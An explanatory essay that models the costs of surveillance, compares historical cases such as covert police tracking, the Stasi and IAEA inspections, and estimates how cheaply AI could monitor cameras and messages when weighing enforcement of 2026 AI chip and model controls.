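# How AI lowers the cost of surveillance, and what that means for enforcing controls on AI

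## What surveillance costs consist of, and which AI controls need enforcing

Surveillance is gathering information about people, places or equipment in order to act on it. Examples include a tax office comparing bank records with tax returns, a shop keeping a camera over the till, and an inspector counting drums of uranium under a treaty. Surveillance has mostly been expensive because people had to be paid to look, listen and read. AI systems can now do much of that work.

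Governments have begun to write rules about who may hold AI chips, who may train large AI models and when a company may release one. Such rules are worth little if nobody can afford to check that people follow them. Cheaper surveillance could make them practical to enforce, but it could also endanger free government. Software that can cheaply read a data centre's logs can also cheaply read a population's messages, and some people fear that a government with that power could make itself permanent. Whether a country can enforce controls on AI without creating that danger depends a lot on which surveillance costs fall, so it helps to examine each cost separately.

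### Taking the cost apart

The shop's camera records every opening hour, but nobody watches the recordings until stock goes missing. The owner has paid for *collection*, which is getting the data, but not for *analysis*, which is working out what the data show, because that would mean paying somebody to watch thousands of hours of ordinary shopping. Without analysis there is hardly any *response*, which is acting on what the data show, for example by stopping the thief or calling the police.

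Costs also divide in another way. The *fixed cost* is what the owner must spend before any watching starts, on the camera, the wiring and the software. For a state it includes passing the laws that allow the watching. The *marginal cost* is the cost of watching one more hour, person, site or chip once the system exists. Put together:

yearly cost = F + N(c + a) + N·r·h

F is the fixed cost, spread over the years the equipment lasts. N is the number of things being watched. For each one, c is the cost of collecting data and a is the cost of analysing it. The analysis flags a share r as suspicious, and following up each flag costs h. Watching one more thing therefore adds c + a + r·h to the total. F stays the same, so the fixed cost per site falls as sites are added, and a system that seems too expensive for ten sites can be worth buying for ten thousand.

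Theטnumbers in this example are invented. The shop is open 4,000 hours a year, so N is 4,000 hours of footage. Storage costs $0.05 an hour. A guard who watches the screen costs $20 an hour, while software that does the same job costs $0.10 an hour but adds $1,000 a year to the fixed cost. Following up a flagged hour costs $30 on average, which covers replaying it, calling the manager and occasionally giving evidence.

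| Yearly cost | Guard, 1% flagged | Software, 1% flagged | Software, 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Collection, N·c | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Analysis, N·a | $80,000 | $400 | $400 |
| Response, N·r·h | $1,200 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Total | $82,400 | $3,800 | $8,600 |

Analysis has become 200 times cheaper, but the total cost has fallen only about 22-fold, and less than tenfold if the software raises alarms more readily than the guard. In the last column, the response accounts for about 70% of the cost. Making the software free (a = 0) would barely reduce the total, which would still be $8,200.

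In this formula, N and r must refer to the same unit. A budget that counts cameras in one place and hours of footage in another will be wrong by a factor of thousands. The follow-up cost h is an average over false alarms that close in minutes and real cases that end in court, so a guess based on the quick ones will be far too low. The formula covers only the watcher's spending and leaves out harm to the people being watched, such as lost privacy or leaked trade secrets.

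### The term that AI lowers

Security technologist Bruce Schneier's December 2023 essay, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one who spies on you reports what you said. Surveillance became cheap once phones and credit cards started producing these records automatically, but spying still required somebody to listen. In the formula, c collapsed first, while a stayed high for anything in ordinary speech.

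Software has long been able to search for keywords cheaply, but this analysis is crude. Schneier calls keyword censorship like China's coarse and easy to bypass, and he suspects that Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages to target advertisements because the keyword data were so poor. Language models have made it cheap to produce analysis good enough to act on. They can cut an hour-long meeting to a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. *AI and Spying*, a later version Schneier wrote for a law journal, cites the legal scholar Gregory Brazeal on how the high cost of labour historically limited how much of the public a state could watch. Schneier gives no prices in either version, and he grants that the tools, like people, miss things and make mistakes, so his case is about the direction of change rather than its size.

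Software can also cheaply analyze old recordings, which the owner has already paid to collect. If the shop had kept five years of footage, reviewing all 20,000 hours would cost $400,000 with a guard and $2,000 with the software.

AI does much less to reduce the other terms. Somebody must still install the meter or get the inspector into the building, so c often stays the same. F may rise, since agencies must buy and test the software and connect it to old systems. The cost of the response may rise too, because an agency that can afford to read everything will be tempted to watch more things and make its alarms more sensitive, which both produce more flags. AI can help to read the flagged files, but searching premises and holding trials still take people.

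### The rules in question

Here, AI controls are limits that a law or treaty places on people and organisations. Researchers also use "AI control" for technical methods of restraining an AI system, which is a separate subject. Several of these legal limits depend on *compute*, the processing power used to train or run AI, which engineers count in operations or chips.

| Control | In plain terms | What somebody must watch |
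|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to certain buyers | Chips, resellers, and the customers of data centres |
| Compute thresholds with reporting | Developers who train with more than a set amount of compute must report it | Large training runs |
| Limits on training | Developers may not train beyond a certain size, or advance beyond a certain speed | Every place where such training could happen |
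| Approval before release | Developers need permission before they offer a model to others | Finished models, and who has access to them |
| Rules on use | Nobody may do certain things with AI | Users, and what they do |

The United States has gone furthest in practice with export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, has been expanding its chip controls since October 2022, with some reversals. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. In November it tightened the rules on remote access, where a customer uses chips in somebody else's data centre over the internet. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law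 firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a rating of computing speed, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

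This changes what N counts in the costing. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May already tied a licence requirement to where the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters, whatever the delivery address. Counting crates at a port can't establish that, so someone has to find out who owns the customer and, since November, who is logging in.

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that she has since revised, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, any developer training a model above the threshold would have to produce transparency reports and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety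 framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Small changes in such definitions can change N a lot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares another federal draft with two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The federal draft covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws use a revenue test only to define "large" developers. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell yet could therefore train a very large model without being covered by the federal draft.

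American limits on training itself are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would let a government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office in its announcement of a bill to monitor self-improving AI. The signers presumably did not think adequate tools existed.

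The United States has arguably had approval before release since the summer, without a law that requires it. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes a 30-day window before release and an explicit ban on mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a preview at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is by Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, but its argument rests largely on dates and on OpenAI's own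 statements. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework it was applying. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would give approval a legal basis. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, worries that an administration with this kind of veto could use it to restrict speech.

Rules on AI use cover the most people. The June order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting computer crime, identity theft and wire fraud committed with AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. For such a rule, N could be the total number of users, and the watcher has to know what each user asked for and did with the answer. This is spying in Schneier's sense, which AI has made much cheaper.

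Rules about compute look easier to enforce, at least in theory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for regulating through compute, and each has a place in the formula. Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity, which makes them detectable and keeps c low. Compute is countable, so a should be low. A few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips, so N can be small near the start of the supply chain. Finally, an authority can keep a chip from someone, which it can hardly do with data or an algorithm. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes from this last property that checking could be tied to enforcement.

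Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the limits of controlling compute. Better algorithms need less of it, some dangerous specialised models need little, and controls give people a reason to evade them. Some of the mechanisms they discuss were in pilots when they wrote, and others still needed basic research. Much of the system for collecting data on compute therefore remains to be built, whereas the system for collecting data on people largely exists, in phones, cards and message archives that commerce has paid for. A fall in *a* helps most where the data already exist, so for now it helps the surveillance of people more than the monitoring of chips, which is a problem for anyone who wants only the latter to be cheap.

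### Checking a rule and enforcing it

*Verification* is checking whether a party follows a rule, and *enforcement* adds consequences if it doesn't. People who propose AI controls often conflate the two, but a plan can easily have one without the other.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). This is a loose form of verification, and a company could drop out without breaking the law. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had told the Senate that voluntary openness would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

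*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, sets out the July version of the Act, which included both licensed independent verifiers and a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Over a year, one violation could bring a fine of up to $365 million, a serious sum even for a developer that spends a billion dollars in three years. But a company deciding whether to cheat will multiply the fine by its chance of being caught. If that chance is one in ten, $365 million becomes $36.5 million. Cheaper analysis can raise the chance of being caught, provided that somebody also pays for the follow-up, because flags that nobody investigates do little to deter cheating.

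The export controls on Anthropic's models show the opposite imbalance. They were imposed before there was any published standard that the company or anyone else could have checked the models against.

Money only partly solves the difficulties of verification. In the contested case in chip controls, Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had said earlier in the year that he had "counted every one" of the chips that went there, and at a hearing in December, according to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he really had. A seller's own count still needs checking, and the checker has to see a good deal of the business to do that. *Verification for International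 AI Governance* (2025), a survey from Oxford, lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with the uneven burden of proof for negative claims. One set of records may be enough to show that a company trained a very large model, but to show that nobody did, an inspector has to account for every cluster of chips big enough for the job, including those whose owners say they are idle.

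## What watching people and inspecting sites cost before AI

Secretly following one suspect around the clock for four weeks costs an American police agency about $185,000. In 2009, one phone company charged police $30 to report a customer's location for a month. Both figures come from *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014), which estimates the cost of different ways to track a person's location.

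### Following a suspect

Bankston and Soltani took their facts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which the police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. They asked what federal agents would have paid to get the same information by other means. They based their estimates on the hourly cost of an FBI agent. An agent costs about $131,000 a year in pay, benefits and the allowance for long hours, and works about 2,600 hours, which comes to about $50 an hour.

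A single agent on foot costs $50 an hour, but the suspect will eventually notice or lose a lone follower. To stay hidden, agents form a "surveillance box" around the suspect, so that somebody is in place whichever way he turns. Five agents cost $250 an hour on foot and $275 in five cars, because each car adds only about $5 an hour.

A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car lets police follow the signal in a single car from a few miles away. This takes two agents instead of five, but both must be on duty the whole time. A GPS tracker needs nobody on duty. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. Phone tracking requires no fitting, so the police pay only the phone company's fee.

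| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Radio beeper, one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

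The saving depends heavily on how long the tracking lasts, so a ratio means little without a duration. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, a summary on his own website, Soltani calls GPS tracking 28 times cheaper than assigning officers. That ratio is for one day, when the $200 for fitting and removing the tracker makes up most of the cost. The 28-day totals spread that $200 over four weeks, which makes GPS tracking 770 times cheaper.

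The phone figures should also be read with caution, because they are the prices companies charged, not what the work cost them. T-Mobile charged 93 times as much as Sprint for four weeks of much the same information. Federal law lets the companies charge only for reasonable costs they directly incur, so either their systems differed enormously or at least one company interpreted those costs too broadly.

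The savings look even larger across many suspects. After the Jones ruling, the FBI said that it had to get warrants for about 3,000 GPS trackers or switch them off. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following 3,000 people covertly would take 15,000 agents, when the bureau had 13,785. The 15,000 figure is too low, because it assumes that every agent works every hour of the week. If agents work the 50-hour week that Bankston and Soltani use to calculate pay, each post needs 3.36 agents, or about 50,000 in total. Following all 3,000 people for four weeks would cost $554 million, compared with $720,000 for the trackers.

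### What the estimates leave out

Bankston and Soltani count only the marginal cost of collecting the data. They leave out equipment, reasoning that an agency spreads its cost over many cases, and they leave out the cost of reviewing the data or acting on them. They therefore estimate c in the earlier formula, but not F, a or r·h.

Leaving out the cost of analysis makes the cheap methods look cheaper than they were. Agents who tail a man also see whom he meets and what he carries, and they can decide on the spot whether it matters, so the $275 an hour for five cars covers much of the analysis as well as the collection. A GPS tracker produces only a list of coordinates. Suppose an agent, at $50 an hour, spends one hour a day working out what they mean. The hour a day is an assumption, but the $50 rate is not. Over 28 days this adds $1,400, which raises the cost of GPS tracking from $240 to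 $1,640. Five cars then cost about 113 times as much as GPS, instead of 770 times.

In this example, analysis makes up 85% of the remaining cost. GPS had already removed most of the cost of collection by 2012, and AI removes much of what was left. The two savings can't be multiplied together, because even if software reads the coordinates for free, the total only falls back to $240.

### High cost as a protection

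Until recently, the police could rarely afford to follow someone for a month, so few people needed a law to prevent it. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls this kind of protection a structural right of privacy. Physical and technical obstacles make some conduct expensive, and the expense protects people much as a legal right would. When technology removes the obstacles, the protection disappears too, usually without a vote or a court ruling. Surden advises policymakers to watch for this and to replace the lost practical barrier with a legal one.

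Justice Samuel Alito made a similar argument in Jones. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified that. Three justices joined his opinion and Sonia Sotomayor agreed with him about long-term tracking, so five of the nine accepted that tracking the suspect for four weeks had invaded his privacy.

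Alito gave no figures for any of this. Bankston and Soltani wrote their essay partly to supply them, and they also proposed that courts should step in when a new technique cuts the cost of surveillance tenfold. Critics can cite the Court's earlier decision on beepers, *United States v. Knotts*, in which it refused to treat efficient policing as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome greater efficiency but object to a sudden, very large increase in police power without new legal limits.

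The high cost of surveillance protected nearly everyone, because few people were worth $185,000 to anybody. It did little for a dissident or union leader whom a government was determined to watch. It worked best against the surveillance of whole populations. In a 2007 case about GPS, Judge Richard Posner compared mass tracking to hiring another ten million police officers to tail every vehicle in the country. At FBI rates, those officers would cost about $1.3 trillion a year. But a government can watch a population by doing much less than tailing everyone, as East Germany did.

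### What East Germany paid

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and foreign intelligence service. At the end of October 1989 it employed 91,015 people full time, according to the historian Walter Süß in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi Records Archive's handbook. East Germany had about 16 million residents, or about 176 for every Stasi employee.

After reunification the German statistical office reworked the old state accounts. In Statistisches Bundesamt's *Einnahmen und Ausgaben des Staatshaushalts 1970 bis 1989* (1994), spending on state security in 1989 comes to 3,562.4 million marks, or 1.3% of all state spending. Per resident, this works out as:

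3,562.4 million marks ÷ 16 million residents ≈ 223 marks a year

Converting this into dollars is awkward, because the East German mark had no meaningful market rate. Süß cites an estimate that in 1988 East German industry had to spend 4.2 marks to earn one West German mark from exports, which would make 223 marks worth about 53 West German ones. But a secret police force mostly buys labour, and East German labour was cheap. For a comparison with other countries, it makes more sense to price the staff at another country's wages. At the FBI rate, the sum is:

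91,015 employees × $130,962 ÷ 16 million residents ≈ $745 a year

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because cooks and guards earn less than FBI agents and the sum leaves out buildings and equipment. At the same density of staff, a country of 335 million people would need about 1.9 million secret policemen, costing about $250 billion a year.

Both sums overstate the cost of watching East Germans because the staff included foreign spies, passport officers and a guards regiment. They also understate it because they include little for the time of informers, most of whom had ordinary jobs and drew no salary from the Stasi. There were roughly 180,000 informers, according to Third Bit's blog post *Big Tech is Like the Stasi*, slightly fewer than historians count. Most did less than a part-time detective would. Süß reports that, of the informers run by the Stasi's district offices in 1985,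 76% were in categories that mainly watched and listened at work or at home, 15% only lent a room for secret meetings, and 2% worked directly on suspected enemies of the state.

Other ministries also bore part of the cost. The Interior Ministry kept a database of every citizen and entered about 50,000 updates a day, and the Stasi became its main user. In the first half of 1987 alone, Stasi offices retrieved 4.7 million records from it. Süß comes close to calling this outsourcing. A modern cost estimate can miss this kind of expense by treating data from a phone company or a tax office as free.

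Surveillance also harms the people being watched, and no budget includes that harm. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares places with different densities of Stasi spies, including places on either side of administrative borders, to separate the effect of spying from other regional differences. After reunification, people still trusted each other and their institutions less where there had been more spies per resident.

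Outsiders badly underestimated the size of the Stasi while it existed. In the early 1980s a leading West German expert put its staff at about 26,000, when it had 78,529. Erich Honecker, who led East Germany until October 1989, later said he had believed the number was about 35,000. Jens Gieseke, who reconstructed the figures from personnel records for the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, finds Honecker's claim hard to believe, but notes that the Stasi refused to give its staffing and wage figures to the state planning commission. Estimates of what a secretive agency spends today could easily be wrong by a similar factor.

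### More files than the Stasi could read

Even the Stasi ran short of money and people. Its budget grew by 86% in the 1970s but by only 33% in the 1980s, as the economy deteriorated. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered his departments to stop adding staff. They resisted, and the number of staff kept growing, though more slowly.

The Stasi had more trouble interpreting information than collecting it. By 1987 the card files of its district offices covered, on average, half of the people living in each district. But Werner Irmler, who ran its central analysis group, complained that the reports reaching the party contained too many unconnected details and too little thought. Much of the work was also routine checking. One department's checks on people, mostly for security clearances and travel applications, doubled between 1980 and 1986 to 12.8 million a year, and in 70 to 75%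 of cases it had nothing on file. By 1988 even Mielke, the head of the Stasi, wanted far fewer investigations.

The Stasi tried to solve this with computers, which for a while made matters worse. Half of the staff in its analysis units spent their time preparing information for other departments and the new central database instead of analysing it. The Stasi also kept its paper cards, partly because it feared that a system failure would paralyse it. When inspectors compared the subject index on cards with the database in several regions, they found discrepancies of between 20% and almost 50%. An AI system will probably bring some of the same costs for entering data, running two systems side by side, and reconciling them.

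Language models could have done much of the summarising and cross-checking that Irmler wanted, but they wouldn't have removed the other obstacle that Süß describes, the political limits on what analysts could conclude. Stasi analysts had to assume that foreign enemies were behind all domestic opposition, and Irmler himself warned them against making judgements that belonged to the party.

### Storage and a modern signals agency

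The Stasi needed rooms full of cards and paper. *Recording Everything*, a 2011 Brookings Institution paper by the engineer John Villasenor, describes how the price of a gigabyte of storage fell from about $85,000 in 1984, in 2011 dollars, to about five cents in 2011. At that price, storing the audio of all the phone calls an average person makes in a year would have cost about 17 cents, or less than $3 million a year for a country with East Germany's population.

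Those are prices for bare disks, and a working archive also needs servers, electricity, backups and staff. Even if these multiplied the cost by ten, it would be trivial next to the cost of listening. Somebody who spends ten minutes a day on the phone produces about 61 hours of audio a year. Paying someone $20 an hour to listen to it, the same wage as the shop's guard in the earlier example, would cost about $1,200. By 2011 a government could therefore afford to store all the audio, but could pay people to listen to very little of it.

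Public figures on the cost of a modern signals agency, which intercepts communications, are poor. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* quotes an estimate that surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) cost $574 per taxpayer a year, or six and a half cents an hour. That estimate can't be right, because with about 140 million taxpayers it implies a budget of about $80 billion, which is closer to what all the American intelligence agencies spent together. The secret budget that Edward Snowden leaked to the Washington Post gave the NSA about $10.8 billion for 2013, or $34 for each of the 315 million people then living in the United States.

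Even the $34 figure is useful mainly as a check on other people's estimates. It isn't the cost of watching an American, because the NSA mainly collects foreign intelligence, and it also makes codes and protects government networks. The figure also doesn't show how many people the NSA watched. The agency could have watched a small number closely or a very large number hardly at all.

### Inspecting nuclear sites

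Controls on AI chips and data centres would involve inspecting equipment as well as watching people. The closest precedent is the nuclear safeguards system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). A few hundred inspectors did this work, visiting each facility between two and three times on average.

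The agency's regular operating budget for 2025 was €435.8 million. That is about €335,000 per facility, which is an upper limit on the cost of inspections because the budget also pays for nuclear safety, medicine and power programmes. Verification has recently taken a little under two fifths of the budget. Assuming a 38% share, it cost about €166 million, or €127,000 per facility and €55,000 per inspection. These figures exclude voluntary contributions from member states.

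These figures are averages, and the €55,000 also pays for seals, cameras, laboratories, satellite images and the office in Vienna where staff compare what inspectors find with what states have declared. One more visit to a site the agency already knows would cost much less. The first visit to a new kind of facility could cost a good deal more, because someone has to work out what to look for.

The IAEA's budget has hardly changed while its safeguards workload has grown. The operating budget is €436.1 million in the agency's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*, the Spanish text of its current budget, almost the same as for 2025. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the rising workload among the agency's challenges, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, on the draft budget for 2027, acknowledges that the growing amount of nuclear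 material and number of facilities will probably require more money. By June, the agency's head had told its board that it could pay for operations only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), which urged member states to pay the contributions they owed. An inspectorate for AI would face the same risk if the states it inspects also finance it.

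A cost per inspection is meaningful only where the state lets inspectors in, since more money won't get them access. The agency stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there. In June its director general told the board that inspectors had just made a routine visit to the Bushehr power station but had been to none of Iran's other declared facilities since his last report.

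### Reviewing the cameras

Between visits, the agency relies partly on sealed cameras in places such as the ponds where reactors keep their spent fuel. Reviewers check the pictures for movements that don't fit what the operator has declared. As with the shop's recordings, most of the pictures show nothing happening, but missing something matters more here.

Reviewers have long had software that skips to the frames where something has changed, so any saving from AI should be measured against that software rather than against a person looking at every picture. To measure it, the agency would have to time its reviewers on the same recordings with the existing software and with the new tool, including the time they spend on false alarms. A budget should assume no saving until somebody has done this. In its statement on the 2027 budget, the European Union supports the agency's use of AI, but for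 administrative and business processes.

Camera review is also only one part of the €127,000. If it made up a tenth of the cost of safeguards (an invented share) and software eliminated that expense, each facility would still cost about €114,000, including flights, inspectors' time, seals and laboratory work.

### Checking exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American controls on AI chips, is small for its task. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and $235 million for 2026. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees, who wrote rules and processed licences for everything from machine tools to chemicals, and also investigated violations.

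The bureau's nearest equivalent to a nuclear inspection is the end-use check. An officer visits a foreign buyer, before or after the goods arrive, to see whether the buyer is genuine and whether the goods are where the licence says they should be. In recent years the bureau has completed somewhat more than a thousand checks a year, covering all kinds of goods. About a dozen officers posted abroad do many of them. Even if the bureau had spent its entire 2024 budget on checks, each would have cost less than $200,000. The real cost must be far lower, since most of the budget went on other work.

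A check covers one buyer at one moment. It can establish that a crate of chips reached a data centre in March, but not that the chips are still there in June, which matters if the buyer means to smuggle them onward. Nuclear inspectors handle this with seals, cameras and repeat visits to facilities they know about. The bureau mostly has paperwork and the option of another visit, which requires the host government's consent.

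### The figures side by side

The table converts the main figures into dollars per year. It extends Bankston and Soltani's prices for the suspects to a full year of continuous tracking, and converts the nuclear facility's cost at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| What the money buys | Cost per year | Main costs not included |
|---|---|---|
| Following one suspect with five cars | $2.4 million | Equipment, legal work |
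| Following one car with a beeper | $920,000 | Equipment, legal work |
| Following one car by GPS | $680 | Reading the data |
| Locating one phone, cheapest company | $360 | Reading the data |
| Stasi staff per resident, at FBI pay | $745 | Informers' time, other ministries, equipment |
| NSA budget per US resident, 2013 | $34 | Work by other agencies and phone companies |
| Storing one person's phone calls, 2011 | $0.17 | Servers, staff, listening |
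| Safeguards at one nuclear facility | About $146,000 | Voluntary contributions, the operator's own costs |
| One overseas export check, 2024 | Under $200,000 (ceiling) | The buyer's own costs |

The figures for suspects and stored calls are marginal costs, while the Stasi, NSA and nuclear figures are averages that include fixed costs. For example, an additional East German resident cost the Stasi almost nothing until someone took an interest in him.

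The intensity of observation differs even more than the price. A suspect followed by five cars is watched for 8,760 hours a year, while a nuclear facility gets two or three visits and perhaps some cameras. The local office had no card for half of East Germany's residents. The prices come from different years, and American prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, but this matters little when the entries differ by factors of thousands.

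The cost of an inspection also depends on whether the party being inspected cooperates. A nuclear operator keeps accounts for the inspectors, declares its material and lets them in, all at its own expense, while a suspect does none of this. A data centre under an AI treaty might cooperate as the operator does, but a smuggler's warehouse would not, so the same inspection could cost very different amounts in the two places.

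None of the averages separates the cost of collection from the cost of analysis, so anyone using them as a baseline for AI has to estimate the split first. Applying AI's savings on analysis to the whole $146,000 would overstate the savings, because that figure also includes the inspector's travel, which software doesn't make cheaper.

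## How to price monitoring done by AI

AI companies publish price lists, so the cost of analysis by AI (a in the earlier formula) is easier to estimate than the cost of a Stasi officer or a nuclear inspector. The companies charge by the *token*, a unit of text or image data equal to about three quarters of an English word. They usually quote a price per million tokens, and they charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. For one camera or one person over a year:

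a = (I × p_in + O × p_out) ÷ 1,000,000

I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens in the year, and p_in and p_out are the prices per million. An estimate then takes four steps:

1. Choose the data stream and the unit to count, such as one camera or one person's messages.
2. Convert a year of it to tokens. Three words of English make about four tokens. For images the number depends on the model and the resolution, and the safest way to find it is to send the model a few hundred typical pictures and look at the bill.
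3. Multiply by the prices of a model that can do the job.
4. Add what the token price leaves out, which is the cost of getting the data, following up flags, and building the system.

### Every camera in America

In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over mass surveillance, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens a frame and an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) at $0.10 per million tokens. Ten-second intervals give 8,640 frames a day, so:

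8,640 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 3.15 billion tokens per camera per year

3,150 million-token units × $0.10 ≈ $315 per camera per year

$315 × 100 million cameras ≈ $31.5 billion per year

The yearly cost, which Patel rounds to $30 billion, comes to about 3.6 cents per camera per hour. Paying guards $20 an hour to watch one screen each would cost $17.5 trillion a year. Patel's unrounded total is $94 for each of 335 million residents. That is more than the NSA's $34 per resident in 2013 and much less than the $745 per resident that the Stasi would have cost if its staff had earned FBI salaries.

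Patel gives no source for the number of cameras, and his other inputs are round numbers too. The total is proportional to each input, so it's worth trying other values. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found input prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives the July 2026 list prices for two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper one, cost $1 per million tokens for input and $6 for output. GPT-5.5, the company's flagship until that summer, cost $5 and $30. The table shows the yearly cost of input tokens for 100 million cameras.

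| One frame every | At $0.01 per million | At $0.10 (Patel) | At $1 (Luna) | At $5 (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | $0.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $53 billion | $263 billion |
| Ten seconds | $3.2 billion | $31.5 billion | $315 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Second | $31.5 billion | $315 billion | $3.2 trillion | $15.8 trillion |

The largest figure in the table is 30,000 times the smallest. The right frame rate depends on what the watcher wants to know. One frame a minute is enough to count the cars in a car park, but a person walking covers about 14 metres in ten seconds and could cross a camera's view between two of Patel's frames. The one-cent column is best treated as a lower bound, because models that cheap may not be able to process images at all.

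Patel's estimate also covers only the cost of input tokens. If output costs six times as much as input, as it does for both OpenAI models, writing a 50-token note on each frame would raise the bill by 30% to $41 billion. Many newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which is billed as output. Five hundred tokens of reasoning per frame would quadruple Patel's estimate to $126 billion.

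A competent engineer would bring the cost down. Simple software can discard frames in which nothing has moved, as nuclear inspectors' software does. If it discarded nine frames in ten (an invented share), Patel's $31.5 billion would fall to $3.2 billion. An agency could also have the cheap model read every frame and send only the interesting ones to a better model. Sending 1% of all frames to GPT-5.5 would add about $16 billion, roughly half of what the cheap model costs to read every frame. The cost of such a system therefore depends heavily on the share of frames sent to the better model, which nobody knows before a trial.

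Schneier (2026) notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that people can now ask an AI plain-language questions about footage. An agency that stores its footage can therefore wait until it has a question and pay to have only the relevant parts read, rather than monitoring continuously. At Patel's rates, reading a camera's footage costs 86 cents a day, so searching one day's footage from 200 cameras around a railway station would cost about $173. An hour of covert surveillance by five FBI agents would cost more, and the FBI would have to choose its suspect in advance.

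### One person's messages

For text, the uncertain quantity is how much people write. Suppose someone sends and receives 150 messages a day, averaging 30 words each. That is 4,500 words, or about 6,000 tokens. Once a day, a model reads the messages and 500 tokens of instructions about what to look for, then writes a 200-token summary. The volumes are assumptions, and the prices are July 2026 list prices.

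| | Tokens per year | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and instructions (input) | 2.37 million | $2.37 | $11.86 |
| Daily summaries (output) | 73,000 | $0.44 | $2.19 |
| Total | 2.45 million | $2.81 | $14.05 |

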